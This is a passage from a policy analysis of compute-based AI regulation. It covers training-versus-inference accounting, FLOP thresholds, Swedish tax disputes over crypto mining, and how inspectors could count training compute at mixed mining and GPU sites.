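| Export of listed chips | No | At purchase | At purchase | At purchase |
| Site above 500 kilowatts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the training-run rule clearly separates the last column from the two before it, and it is also the hardest to check from outside.

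### A treaty that permits inference

Regulators can avoid this problem by using computing capacity to decide which sites to inspect and training compute to decide what is illegal. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could continue to run existing models.

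Monitoring would therefore cover even a small GPU mine. Mining would presumably stay legal, since the limits apply to training and to research that could lead to superintelligence, but the owner would have to accept oversight to continue. That requirement might be reasonable under a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but very hard to defend in an ordinary reporting law.

The limits would also leave inspectors little time, because by the earlier figures the 100-megawatt building could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 hours. Inspectors would therefore need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing. They would also need a clear distinction between training, which the treaty restricts, and inference, which it allows.

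### Where training ends and inference begins

The line between training and inference used to be fairly clear. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, says that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the final adjustment changes the weights.

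The proportions can be surprising. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to produce a token (a word or part of one), and the computer needs about six to learn from it. If it learns once from every token, producing them takes 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25% of the operations. But chips usually produce text less efficiently than they learn from it, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Suppose they reach 10% of top speed when producing text and 30% when learning. The relative times are then

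2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 for producing text, and 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 for learning.

Inference takes half of the chip-hours in this training run, or 80% if the developer throws away three of every four attempts. In the second case, an inspector who checked machines at random during the run would find about four out of five running inference.

Producing attempts and updating the weights don't have to happen in the same building. The machines that produce attempts need new weights only from time to time, and the text they send back is small. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 using contributors' GPUs in many places to produce the attempts. A converted mine without fast networking could also produce attempts. The old 100-gigabit condition would not cover it, and under a treaty that permits inference, its operator could truthfully say that no weights had changed on the site.

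Laws differ on how much of this to count. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and is most naturally read as counting the attempts too, since the learning can't happen without them. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. The American order did not, according to Epoch AI, and this could leave out a large amount of compute. For Microsoft's small model phi-4, generating synthetic data used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case.

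Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the original's training compute. Rules that count only the student's training run miss the compute used to train the teacher. But counting all of the teacher's compute again for every student would be excessive, because one teacher can train dozens of students.

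Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability for relatively few operations. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built from GPT-4o, scored 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question. A training threshold doesn't count this extra compute, because it happens when somebody uses the model. Access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment can improve results further with no more training.

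SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It classifies computing by its purpose, which avoids having to separate training from inference. Inference by an agent designing a better model would count towards the cap, but inference to answer a customer would not. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill, but in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) they warn that developers could lower their reported share by choosing how to measure their operations. The cap would start in April 2027, but independent checks of the companies' compute reports would not begin until October 2028.

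Mining could also lower the share. If the bill counted every operation on a developer's GPUs in the total, mining on idle ones would raise the total and allow more research under the same percentage. The drafters could prevent this by excluding mining from the total, but an auditor would then have to identify which operations were mining.

### What remains of the 10²⁶ line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives strong evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts some such Claude models below that number. According to backslashN, an Anthropic colleague later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the later training stages that SB 53 adds to the count would not bring those models over the threshold.

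Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic still has duties under the law if even one of its models meets that definition, but it doesn't have to publish the model report the law requires for the others. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods developed since then could produce an equally capable model with about 10²⁶. If he is right, matching a model that was clearly above the threshold at the start of the year could take only about the threshold amount of compute by the end.

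Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared it with leading models, which he put at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, because it showed that most Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they were above it at all. The threshold could still burden smaller developers, though a revenue test like California's would exempt most of them.

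Others want to raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to move the EU's threshold up to 10²⁶ because the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. Both sides have a point because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the few largest projects has to rise as those projects grow, but one meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as better methods reduce the compute needed for that ability, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

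A measure closer to ability might stay useful for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, thinks loss is a much better guide to capability than total training compute. But Kaplan also warns that large-scale reinforcement learning has made models much more capable with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Companies could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and an inspector at a data centre cannot read a model's loss from the hardware.

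The US government has begun to intervene without publishing a trigger. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Just Security notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing, which would have needed authority from Congress anyway. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to release it.

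Officials with that much discretion can act on a dangerous model whatever its FLOP count. But the owner of a converted crypto mine can't look up whether a tenant's model needs approval, or which records to keep in case someone asks for them. With a published FLOP threshold, the owner and tenant would at least know when to start checking their obligations.

State rules may change again soon. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California's governor announced recommendations for baseline standards covering all AI companies and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law would override state rules on model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it when the article appeared.

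Despite these problems, compute works reasonably well as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Epoch AI points out that developers roughly allocate training compute in advance, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that the figures are comparable across companies. The most capable models will probably still come from developers who spend a lot on computing. California's legislators seem to have understood the limits of this approach, because they wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

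A filter of this kind should probably trigger a report and a closer look, with licences required only for models that fail it. The filter's level also determines how many converted mines an overseer has to worry about. To complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% of top speed, a developer needs about 43,000 H100s and 70 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP under the same conditions needs about 4,300 H100s and 7 megawatts. Many more mining sites could supply that, and satellites cannot readily find a facility that small.

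## Learning from rules that already separate mining from other computing

A regulator looking for clusters of a few megawatts would depend heavily on what operators declare about their own sites. Tax and energy authorities already have some experience with such declarations. In Sweden, two taxes have treated the same kind of mine in opposite ways, and operators face large bills because the tax agency rejected their descriptions of their work. In the United States, the federal energy statistics agency sent a survey to miners alone, dropped it after a lawsuit, and now plans to survey all but the smallest data centres.

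### A mine that counted as a data centre

Until July 2023, Sweden taxed data centres' electricity at 0.6 öre (0.006 kronor) per kilowatt-hour, much lower than the standard rate. To qualify, a site needed at least 0.1 megawatts of installed equipment, not counting cooling, and its operator's main business had to be information services, information processing or renting out server space. The law did not mention mining. In its notes on the law, the government gave cloud storage and email as typical uses and left unclear cases to the officials and courts applying it.

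Xpecunia Nordic, a company planning a 1.1-megawatt mine, asked for an advance ruling on whether the mine would be a data centre. In July 2021 a tax board decided by five votes to two that it would. Sweden's highest administrative court, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen, agreed in February 2022 in *HFD 2022 ref. 5*. The Tax Agency itself had asked for that result. The judges found no guidance on what "information processing" covered, so they consulted an encyclopaedia and a dictionary. These described it as storing, searching and solving problems by computer, which the judges concluded was broad enough to include mining.

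A rule that uses an everyday term such as "data centre" or "information processing" will therefore probably cover mining unless the drafters exclude it by name. The American cluster threshold avoided this problem with the words "for training AI".

The test of an operator's main business would cause more trouble if an AI regulator copied it. The tax board measured it by turnover and required at least 75% to come from qualifying work. Mining and AI would both have qualified, so the board had no need to separate them. Suppose instead that a law used turnover to decide whether a mixed site was mainly a mine. By the earlier estimate, renting out GPUs brings in about 25 times as much as Bitcoin mining for the same electricity. If the 100-megawatt building used 20 megawatts for AI and 80 for mining, the AI share of its turnover would be

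(20 × 25) ÷ (20 × 25 + 80 × 1) ≈ 86%.

The building would count as an AI site by turnover, even though mining would use most of its power. Even if rent brought in only half as much, AI would account for about three-quarters of the turnover. The test fails more seriously when an operator trains its own model, because the model earns nothing until people start using it. If the operator used 80 megawatts for training and mined with the other 20, all of its turnover would come from mining.

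Sweden ended the lower rate for all data centres, not only mines, so nobody had to decide any longer which sites deserved it. The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners' Pivot to AI* reports the government's reasoning that the electricity might be more useful in sectors that employ more people. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, separately criticised state support for data centres, concluding that the government had not ensured that anyone considered the important effects. HIVE Digital Technologies, a Canadian miner with sites in the northern town of Boden, said the change added about 0.30 kronor to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. For a building drawing 100 megawatts all year, that would come to about 263 million kronor, or $27 million.

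### Value added tax and the missing customer

Under value added tax (VAT), a company charges tax on its sales and can reclaim the tax it paid on purchases, but only those it uses to make taxable sales. The Swedish Tax Agency holds that mining is not a taxable sale, because the coins come from the network and the miner has no identifiable customer. A miner therefore cannot reclaim VAT on its machines, while a company that sells computing power to a customer can.

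A lot of money can depend on that description. Bodens kommun, the local council, reports in *Data Center Makes AI Push in Boden* (2025) that HIVE invested $66 million in new equipment in 2021, when its Swedish unit bought powerful GPUs. At Sweden's standard VAT rate of 25%, the tax on that equipment is $16.5 million. The council now presents the same investment as a possible foundation for AI in Boden, so the tax treatment of chips bought by a mining company could change even if the chips stay in the same building.

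Karlgren (2026), in *Halv miljard i en razzia mot kryptoföretag*, reports two rounds of audits. Between 2020 and 2023 the agency raised the tax bills of 18 mining companies by a total of one billion kronor. Between 2024 and 2026 it raised the bills of nine companies by 529 million, of which 471 million was VAT and the rest penalties. The average was between 55 and 60 million kronor per company in both rounds, so the first round does not seem to have ended the practice. But the agency chooses which companies to audit, so we can't tell from its totals how common the practice is among miners in general.

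Patrik Lillqvist, the agency's head of intelligence, said the companies often used special arrangements to hide their mining. He called the investigations complex, partly because it was hard to establish who was really using the machines and for what kind of work. An AI regulator would have to answer both questions in less time.

HIVE's dispute has gone furthest through the courts. HIVE Digital Technologies' filing *Commitments and Contingencies* lists nine dates on which one of its Swedish units received tax decisions and ten for the other, from December 2022 to March 2026. The Energy Mag gives the fullest account of the arguments, in an article it says an AI agent helped to write. HIVE says that it sold hashrate as a service to identifiable customers. One possible customer is a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their guesses and share the coins, and selling to one would give HIVE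 the customer that VAT law requires.

The machines do the same calculations whether HIVE mines for itself or sells its hashrate to a pool. Even a perfect record of the workload would not have settled the case, because the legal question was who had bought what from whom. A rule on AI training can avoid this problem by applying to the training, whoever pays for it. The rule would still have to specify who is responsible, and contracts between companies in the same group could make that person hard to identify.

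Two Swedish courts have ruled against HIVE. In July 2026 the company asked Sweden's highest administrative court to hear its case, although its Swedish lawyers thought success unlikely. HIVE set aside 822 million kronor ($84.7 million), more than its worldwide revenue for the quarter. The company still says that EU guidance, an advance ruling, a forensic technology report and the opinion of a Swedish VAT professor support its position. Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills* reports that one of the Swedish units has entered financial reconstruction because it cannot pay.

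A dispute involving Northern Data, the German former crypto miner whose estimate of conversion losses appeared earlier, is closer to the problem of a mixed site. In September 2025 investigators searched premises in Frankfurt, Boden and Luleå and arrested four people in an inquiry into suspected VAT fraud of more than €100 million. There has been no criminal finding against the company. Northern Data said the authorities had misunderstood both its GPU cloud business and its older mining operations.

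The Tax Agency has proposed refusing about 518 million kronor of deductions at two Northern Data subsidiaries, including possible penalties. It argues that some of the work in Boden was mining. The company replies that it supplied infrastructure and services to others, and that the agency may have relied on incomplete operating data. The proposals were not final when The Energy Mag's article appeared. Records made at the time, showing who used each machine and for what, would have left much less in dispute, whichever side is right.

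### From mining to AI in Boden

HIVE responded to the tax decisions partly by giving up mining in Boden. In March 2026 it said mining there might no longer be economic, because it was uncertain of recovering VAT and had to provide security for the disputed bills. It began shutting down ASICs at its larger site and refitting a separate 7-megawatt site for AI. Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026) reports that the local council then approved HIVE's purchase of the larger, 32-megawatt site. HIVE plans to convert that site too, and has signed a non-binding letter of intent for an AI customer to take up to 25 megawatts.

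At the power use assumed earlier, 25 megawatts would run about 15,600 H100s. With fast networking, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about 25 days. HIVE was already expanding into AI elsewhere, so the tax dispute only partly explains the conversion. But the tax decisions helped turn a hall that could not be used to train a model into one that may soon be. An AI regulator would want to hear about such decisions early.

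Some operators in Boden have started to describe their sites as AI or high-performance computing, according to Crowdfund Insider, while the Swedish tax agency continues to classify much of their past work as mining. A Swedish tax official may therefore be dealing with mining labeled as AI, while an AI regulator has more reason to worry about AI work labeled as mining.

### Surveying miners, then surveying everyone

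The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, tried to separate miners from other data centres by surveying only miners. The survey went to 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). It was compulsory, and EIA had obtained emergency permission to skip the usual process.

Riot Platforms, a listed miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued over the survey on 22 February 2024. Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024) quotes their complaint of "sloppy government process, contrived and self-inflicted urgency". They also objected to handing over sensitive information and accused the agency of giving in to political pressure. A federal judge in Texas blocked the survey for 14 days. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Wins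 Order Blocking Dep't of Energy's Unlawful Demand* (2024), an announcement by the miners' lawyers, argues that EIA had not shown how skipping the normal steps would prevent harm to the public.

EIA settled on 1 March, eight days after the miners sued, on terms that Baker McKenzie calls very favourable to them. Rowe (2024), in *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash*, reports that the government abandoned the emergency survey. Because the parties settled, no court gave a final ruling on whether the government may single out miners. The case is therefore better evidence against using emergency powers for a routine survey than against surveying miners.

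A list of miners would soon have gone out of date. Core Scientific and IREN both earned most of their revenue from mining in 2025, but most of it from AI by the autumn of 2026. An agency that chose survey recipients by their main business would have had to revise its list at least once a year.

EIA's next attempt covered data centres in general. In March 2026 it announced three voluntary pilot studies, for which it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, cooling, the site and its servers. The journalist Laila Kearney reports that Tristan Abbey, who heads the agency, called the work a "data exploration exercise".

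Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) objected that the pilots covered only a fraction of American data centres and that each company had to report on just one of its sites. The office also published Abbey's reply, in which he said he planned a compulsory survey with a public comment period, a step EIA skipped in 2024.

EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. It would go to about 1,400 respondents each year and cover every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) calculates from EIA's figures that each response would take about 8.7 hours and cost roughly $830. That is a small cost for a site with 600 or more H100s. But the notice does not list the questions or state whether companies must answer. The comment period runs until 26 January 2027.

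The proposal's definition of a data centre would probably include mines. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), it covers buildings, or clearly marked-off parts of them, that house servers, storage and network equipment, along with their cooling and backup power. EIA had used similar wording for the pilots in its letter to Warren. Because part of a building can count as a facility, the operator of a mixed site could report its GPU hall separately from its ASIC hall. A single figure for the whole building would combine the two, as a meter at the gate does.

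An AI regulator could not look up individual companies' answers, because EIA would publish only totals under a law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys. Companies have less reason to lie when an answer cannot lead to a penalty, so using the answers for enforcement might make them less accurate. The regulator could still use the totals to check its own register. If EIA counted 1,400 data centres and the register held 900 of the same size, the regulator would know it was missing some, but not which ones.

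商傳媒 describes other American measures that are based on size, regardless of workload. A bill that Congress passed on 1 December 2026 would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already fill in. The federal energy regulator has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more on a register of large loads, a standard that also applies in PJM, the grid covering much of the eastern United States. The body that sets reliability standards for the grid has proposed rules for computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at more than 100 kilovolts.

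Under these measures, operators have little reason to argue about whether they are mining, because a mine and an AI data centre of the same size have the same duties. But the measures miss some sites that an AI regulator would care about. The register would include a building with 50 megawatts of H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, but not the 7-megawatt cluster from the earlier example, which is large enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. EIA's 1-megawatt threshold would include both.

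### Using the same evidence to look for training

Site visits help both a tax official looking for hidden mining and an AI regulator looking for hidden training. If an official finds a hall of mining ASICs, the owner cannot credibly claim to be selling AI services from it, and an AI regulator can rule out those machines. Both officials learn much less from a hall of GPUs, though the AI regulator can at least check it for fast networking.

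Purchase records would help with the GPUs. A company needs invoices to reclaim VAT in the European Union, and an importer files a customs declaration. These documents can show which chips a company bought, how many and when, and whether it also bought networking equipment and liquid cooling. But smugglers are unlikely to file either document, and chips that travel from Germany to Sweden need no customs declaration because both countries are in the EU's single market. If a tenant owns the machines, the invoices are in the tenant's accounts, not the landlord's.

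Electricity meters are useful for checking a site's size. An operator that declares 5 megawatts of GPUs but draws 40 needs to explain the difference, whatever the machines are doing. Sweden's lower electricity tax, EIA's proposed survey and the 50-megawatt measures all use electrical capacity to decide which sites to cover, but not to identify the type of computing.

Income records are much better at exposing hidden mining than at confirming a claim to be mining. A tax official who finds unexplained coins has good evidence that somebody mined them. But an operator that was secretly training a model could buy coins on an exchange and record them as mining income. By the earlier estimate, it would need about $11 million of coins to match two months of mining by the building's 60,000 GPUs, and it could recover most of that money by selling the coins afterwards. The regulator should therefore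 ask for evidence that the coins came from mining, such as a pool's own record of its payments, though even a genuine payment might be for work done by ASICs in another building.

Comparing what an operator tells different authorities may be more useful than relying on any one declaration. Suppose a company in Sweden buys $1 billion of GPUs. If it tells the Tax Agency that it sells AI services, it can reclaim $250 million of VAT. If it then tells an AI regulator that the same GPUs are mining, the two statements conflict. To avoid this, it would have to give up the refund. The rulings against HIVE make it harder to claim the refund by calling the mining a service.

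The legislature would have to let the AI regulator see tax records, which tax agencies normally keep confidential. The comparison would not work in the United States, which has no VAT. A government or a very rich company might also decide that secrecy was worth $250 million.

The slow pace of tax enforcement is the hardest part to adapt. HIVE received its first tax decision in December 2022 and was still seeking an appeal in July 2026. In that time, the 60,000 H100s in the inspector's building could have completed about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Delay matters less for tax because a company can repay it years later with interest, whereas a regulator cannot recover a model once people have copied it.

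Sweden can refuse a refund or demand security while a dispute is still in the courts, and HIVE's experience suggests that this can make a business uneconomic before the highest court rules. An AI regulator could use a milder interim measure, requiring separate meters and a job log for any GPU hall whose workload is in dispute. An honest miner could then keep mining, and the regulator would have current evidence instead of trying to reconstruct the work from contracts several years later.

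## Counting the compute at a mixed site

The inspector could use separate meters and a job log to count the site's compute. Suppose the operator of the 100-megawatt building declares that 60 megawatts go to H100s and 40 megawatts to Bitcoin ASICs. Even without knowing how the GPUs were used, the inspector can calculate the most computation they could have performed.

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a cluster, whatever the purpose. No single job can have used more than that total. If a customer's total for two years is 10²⁴ FLOP, the customer hasn't trained a model above California's threshold on those machines in that period.

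### Two ways to estimate the total

The theoretical budget is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the time the customer had them, and an assumed share of top speed reached. To calculate it, a provider needs only its existing billing records, which show what hardware each customer had and for how long. Cloud companies bill some machines by the second or hour and others by the day or month, so they usually know the time quite precisely. Customers would find it very difficult to alter these records. Heim and colleagues expect that only a few of any provider's customers will have a large enough budget to train a frontier model, so a provider can use this estimate to decide whom to look at with little effort.

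The empirical budget replaces the assumed share with measurements. Counters on each chip record how many instructions it has carried out, though reading them may require the manufacturer's software. The flow of data in and out of a chip's memory gives another estimate, and traffic between machines shows which of them were working on the same job. A provider that can't access the machines can use their power draw instead. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so someone would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip. The empirical total is only an upper limit on the compute used by any one job, because some of the operations may belong to other jobs.

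Mining can make that limit very loose. A GPU that hashes all day counts as busy, but it does none of the matrix arithmetic that its advertised top speed measures. An auditor who multiplied its busy hours by that speed would credit the miner with an enormous amount of AI compute.

At a mixed site, the landlord and the tenant may each hold only some of these records, as Core Scientific and CoreWeave do. An operator who uses its own GPUs has no customer bills, so the inspector would have to start with a list of chips and a meter.

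### The sum for the 100-megawatt building

Allow 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server and cooling. This is slightly below the figure used so far, but it gives a round 40,000 GPUs for 60 megawatts. Each has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If training reaches 34% of that speed, the share that Heim and colleagues assume, then

40,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.34 ≈ 1.345 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

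or about 1.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The GPUs would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 86 days. If half of their time went to mining or to running a chatbot, they would take about 172 days.

Heim and colleagues give a higher requirement in a footnote: around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at the same 34%. With the inputs above, about 38,000 would be enough, and 60,000 would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They don't state the assumed chip speed there, but it would have to be about 630 trillion FLOP/s to give the 60,000 figure. The discrepancy could matter because a rule that covered only customers with 60,000 or more H100s would not cover this building.

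Changing one assumption at a time shows which facts are worth checking. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives a speed of 162 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a cabinet of 72 GB200s, a later Nvidia chip. The GB200 row uses that speed and an assumed power draw of 150 kilowatts per cabinet, including cooling.

| What differs from the declaration | AI chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
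|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 86 |
| The meter reads 2% too low | 40,800 | 84 |
| Training reaches 40% of top speed | 40,000 | 73 |
| The GPUs are GB200s | 28,800 | 53 |
| The declared ASICs are H100s | 66,700 | 52 |
| Training uses 8-bit numbers | 40,000 | 43 |

A more accurate meter would correct the estimate by about two days. Opening some cabinets in the supposed ASIC hall or reading the model numbers on the GPUs could each correct it by more than a month. An inspector with a limited budget should therefore check chip types before paying for better meters.

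The 86 days are a realistic estimate, but a skilled developer might finish sooner by getting more than 34% of the chips' peak speed. To find the shortest possible time, the inspector would have to assume that the H100s ran at full speed on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15 days. Real training runs don't come close to that speed. An overseer could use the 15-day figure to clear small customers with certainty and the 86-day figure to decide which of the others to visit first.

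### Adding up over months

The GPUs need to train on only 86 days in a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and they could be mining whenever an inspector visits. If the inspector makes four surprise visits on random days, there is about a 34% chance that all of them miss the training. With twelve visits, the chance falls to about 4%. Both figures assume that the operator can't switch the GPUs to mining before the inspector gets inside.

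Visits also give a poor measure of the training they catch. If three visits out of twelve found training, the best guess would be that the GPUs trained for a quarter of the year, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 57%. The GPUs can perform about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the training could have used anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspector would know that somebody had trained a model but not whether the run crossed California's threshold.

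The overseer needs a running total of training compute that does not reset too soon. Suppose a tenant trains one model for 30 days each quarter, saves it, and leaves the GPUs to mine for the other two months. Each quarter's training uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The model crosses the threshold in the third quarter, but quarterly reports that restart from zero would never show it. The log could record GPU-hours instead of FLOP, since 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 83 million H100-hours at 34% of top speed.

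How long the total should run depends on how long a developer would be willing to spend on one model. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume no more than about 18 months, and say that about 100 days is typical. Rahman derives a limit from the fact that a developer who waits can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. The longest sensible run is then

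T = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending).

At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that sharply slowed AI progress, it would be about two years, so a two-year running total would cover both cases. The alternating run takes 172 days, which is already longer than a developer racing to the frontier should accept today, though someone who only wanted a capable model in secret might accept it.

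Keeping a running total of compute over a long period is a very good way to rule out small sites. A customer running H100s at 34% of top speed needs about 6,300 of them, drawing 9 megawatts, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 months. The overseer could ignore any smaller customer, unless it might be working with others. For the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit falls to about 630 H100s and just under 1 megawatt.

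The total can't rule out a training run above the threshold for long, because the GPUs in the inspector's building add another 10²⁶ FLOP every 86 days if they stay busy. Separate totals for each tenant would help. If four unrelated companies rented 10,000 GPUs each, each would need about 344 days to cross the threshold. After that, the inspector has to establish which hours went to something other than training, and an operator of a mixed site will often say they went to mining.

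### Checking the mining against the coins

Bitcoin's public records offer a way to test what the operator says about the 40-megawatt ASIC hall. Heim and colleagues don't propose this check, and neither do Seferis and Fist or Rahman, so it is a suggestion rather than an established method. It compares the coins that the hall should earn with those that it did earn:

expected coins per day = (site's hashrate ÷ network's hashrate) × blocks per day × new coins per block,

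where a block is one batch of transactions. At the efficiency assumed earlier for a recent ASIC, 17.5 joules per terahash (10¹² guesses), 40 megawatts should produce about 2.29 exahashes (2.29 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the whole network at 1,038.6 exahashes per second on 27 November. The network aims for 144 blocks a day and pays 3.125 new bitcoin for each, so the hall should earn

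2.286 ÷ 1,038.6 × 144 × 3.125 ≈ 0.99 bitcoin a day.

Transaction fees add about 0.6%, bringing the total to almost exactly one bitcoin, worth about $60,000 at that day's price. The network figure seems reliable, since 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026) reports that the mining firm Luxor estimated 1,033 exahashes per second four days earlier, which is less than 1% lower.

The inspector should make the comparison in bitcoin rather than dollars, because Bitcoin's price fell by about a quarter between 29 October and 27 November. The comparison also has to use the mining difficulty on the dates in question. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), difficulty dropped to 124.93 trillion in mid-June and rose to 148.36 trillion in October. The same 40 megawatts would have earned about 1.15 bitcoin a day at June's low and 0.97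 at October's high.

The precision of the check depends on how the miner gets paid. Some pools pay a fixed amount for each guess, whether or not the pool finds a block, so a month's payments should match the calculation closely after the pool's fee. A miner working alone has income that depends on luck. This hall would find nine or ten blocks in an average month, but six or thirteen wouldn't be surprising, so a month of income can't show whether a fifth of the ASICs are missing. A year of income, with about 116 blocks expected, could suggest that they are missing but couldn't confirm it.

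A hall that draws 40 megawatts but earns only half a bitcoin a day may be running old ASICs, or it may be using half the power for something else. ASICs that use 30 joules per terahash would earn only 0.58 bitcoin a day from 40 megawatts. If half the power is instead running H100s, another 20 megawatts of them would cut the time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP from 86 days to about 65. The inspector needs to know which ASIC models are in the hall before drawing any conclusion.

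Even an ordinary miner's reported hashrate and output may not match. NewsBTC's *BitFuFu's October Bitcoin Mining Output Falls Despite Steady Hashrate* (2026) reports that the miner BitFuFu produced 137 bitcoin in October, down from 167 in September, while the hashrate it managed stayed close to 19.5 exahashes per second. That much hashrate, running all month, should have earned at least 256 bitcoin, even at October's highest difficulty. A "managed" hashrate can include machines that were switched off for part of the month or whose owners keep the coins, so the gap is not a sign of hidden AI work. An inspector who treated every such gap as suspicious would spend a lot of time investigating innocent companies.

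When the figures match, they show that somebody did the hashing, but only a visit can establish where. The coins are most useful between visits, as a sign that the ASICs seen in March were probably still using that power in May.

The same comparison, using the difficulty of whichever coin the GPUs mined, could support a claim that they were mining. The overseer could then subtract the mining hours from the running total. This would not be safe for matrix-multiplication mining, because it can earn coins from AI work.

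### Jobs split between accounts and providers

A running total for each tenant works only if the tenant keeps the whole job under one name. A tenant could evade it by splitting the job among several names, which is called structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. Heim and colleagues think that a single provider can detect structuring fairly easily across its own data centres, but that several providers would have to share information. They therefore want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as the total. A customer who leaves after a month with a modest total may have been computing fast enough to cross the threshold in three months.

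Seferis and Fist turn this into a procedure. They assume that:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training
- those providers can record each job's compute, speed and network use without reading its code
- they know who their customers are
- they report large jobs to each other or to a central body
- developers want a finished model within about 18 months.

The procedure first sorts jobs by whether they are training. If a customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise the provider compares the job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as not training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the compute threshold at 10²⁴ operations, below the law's 10²⁶, to catch the pieces of a larger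 run.

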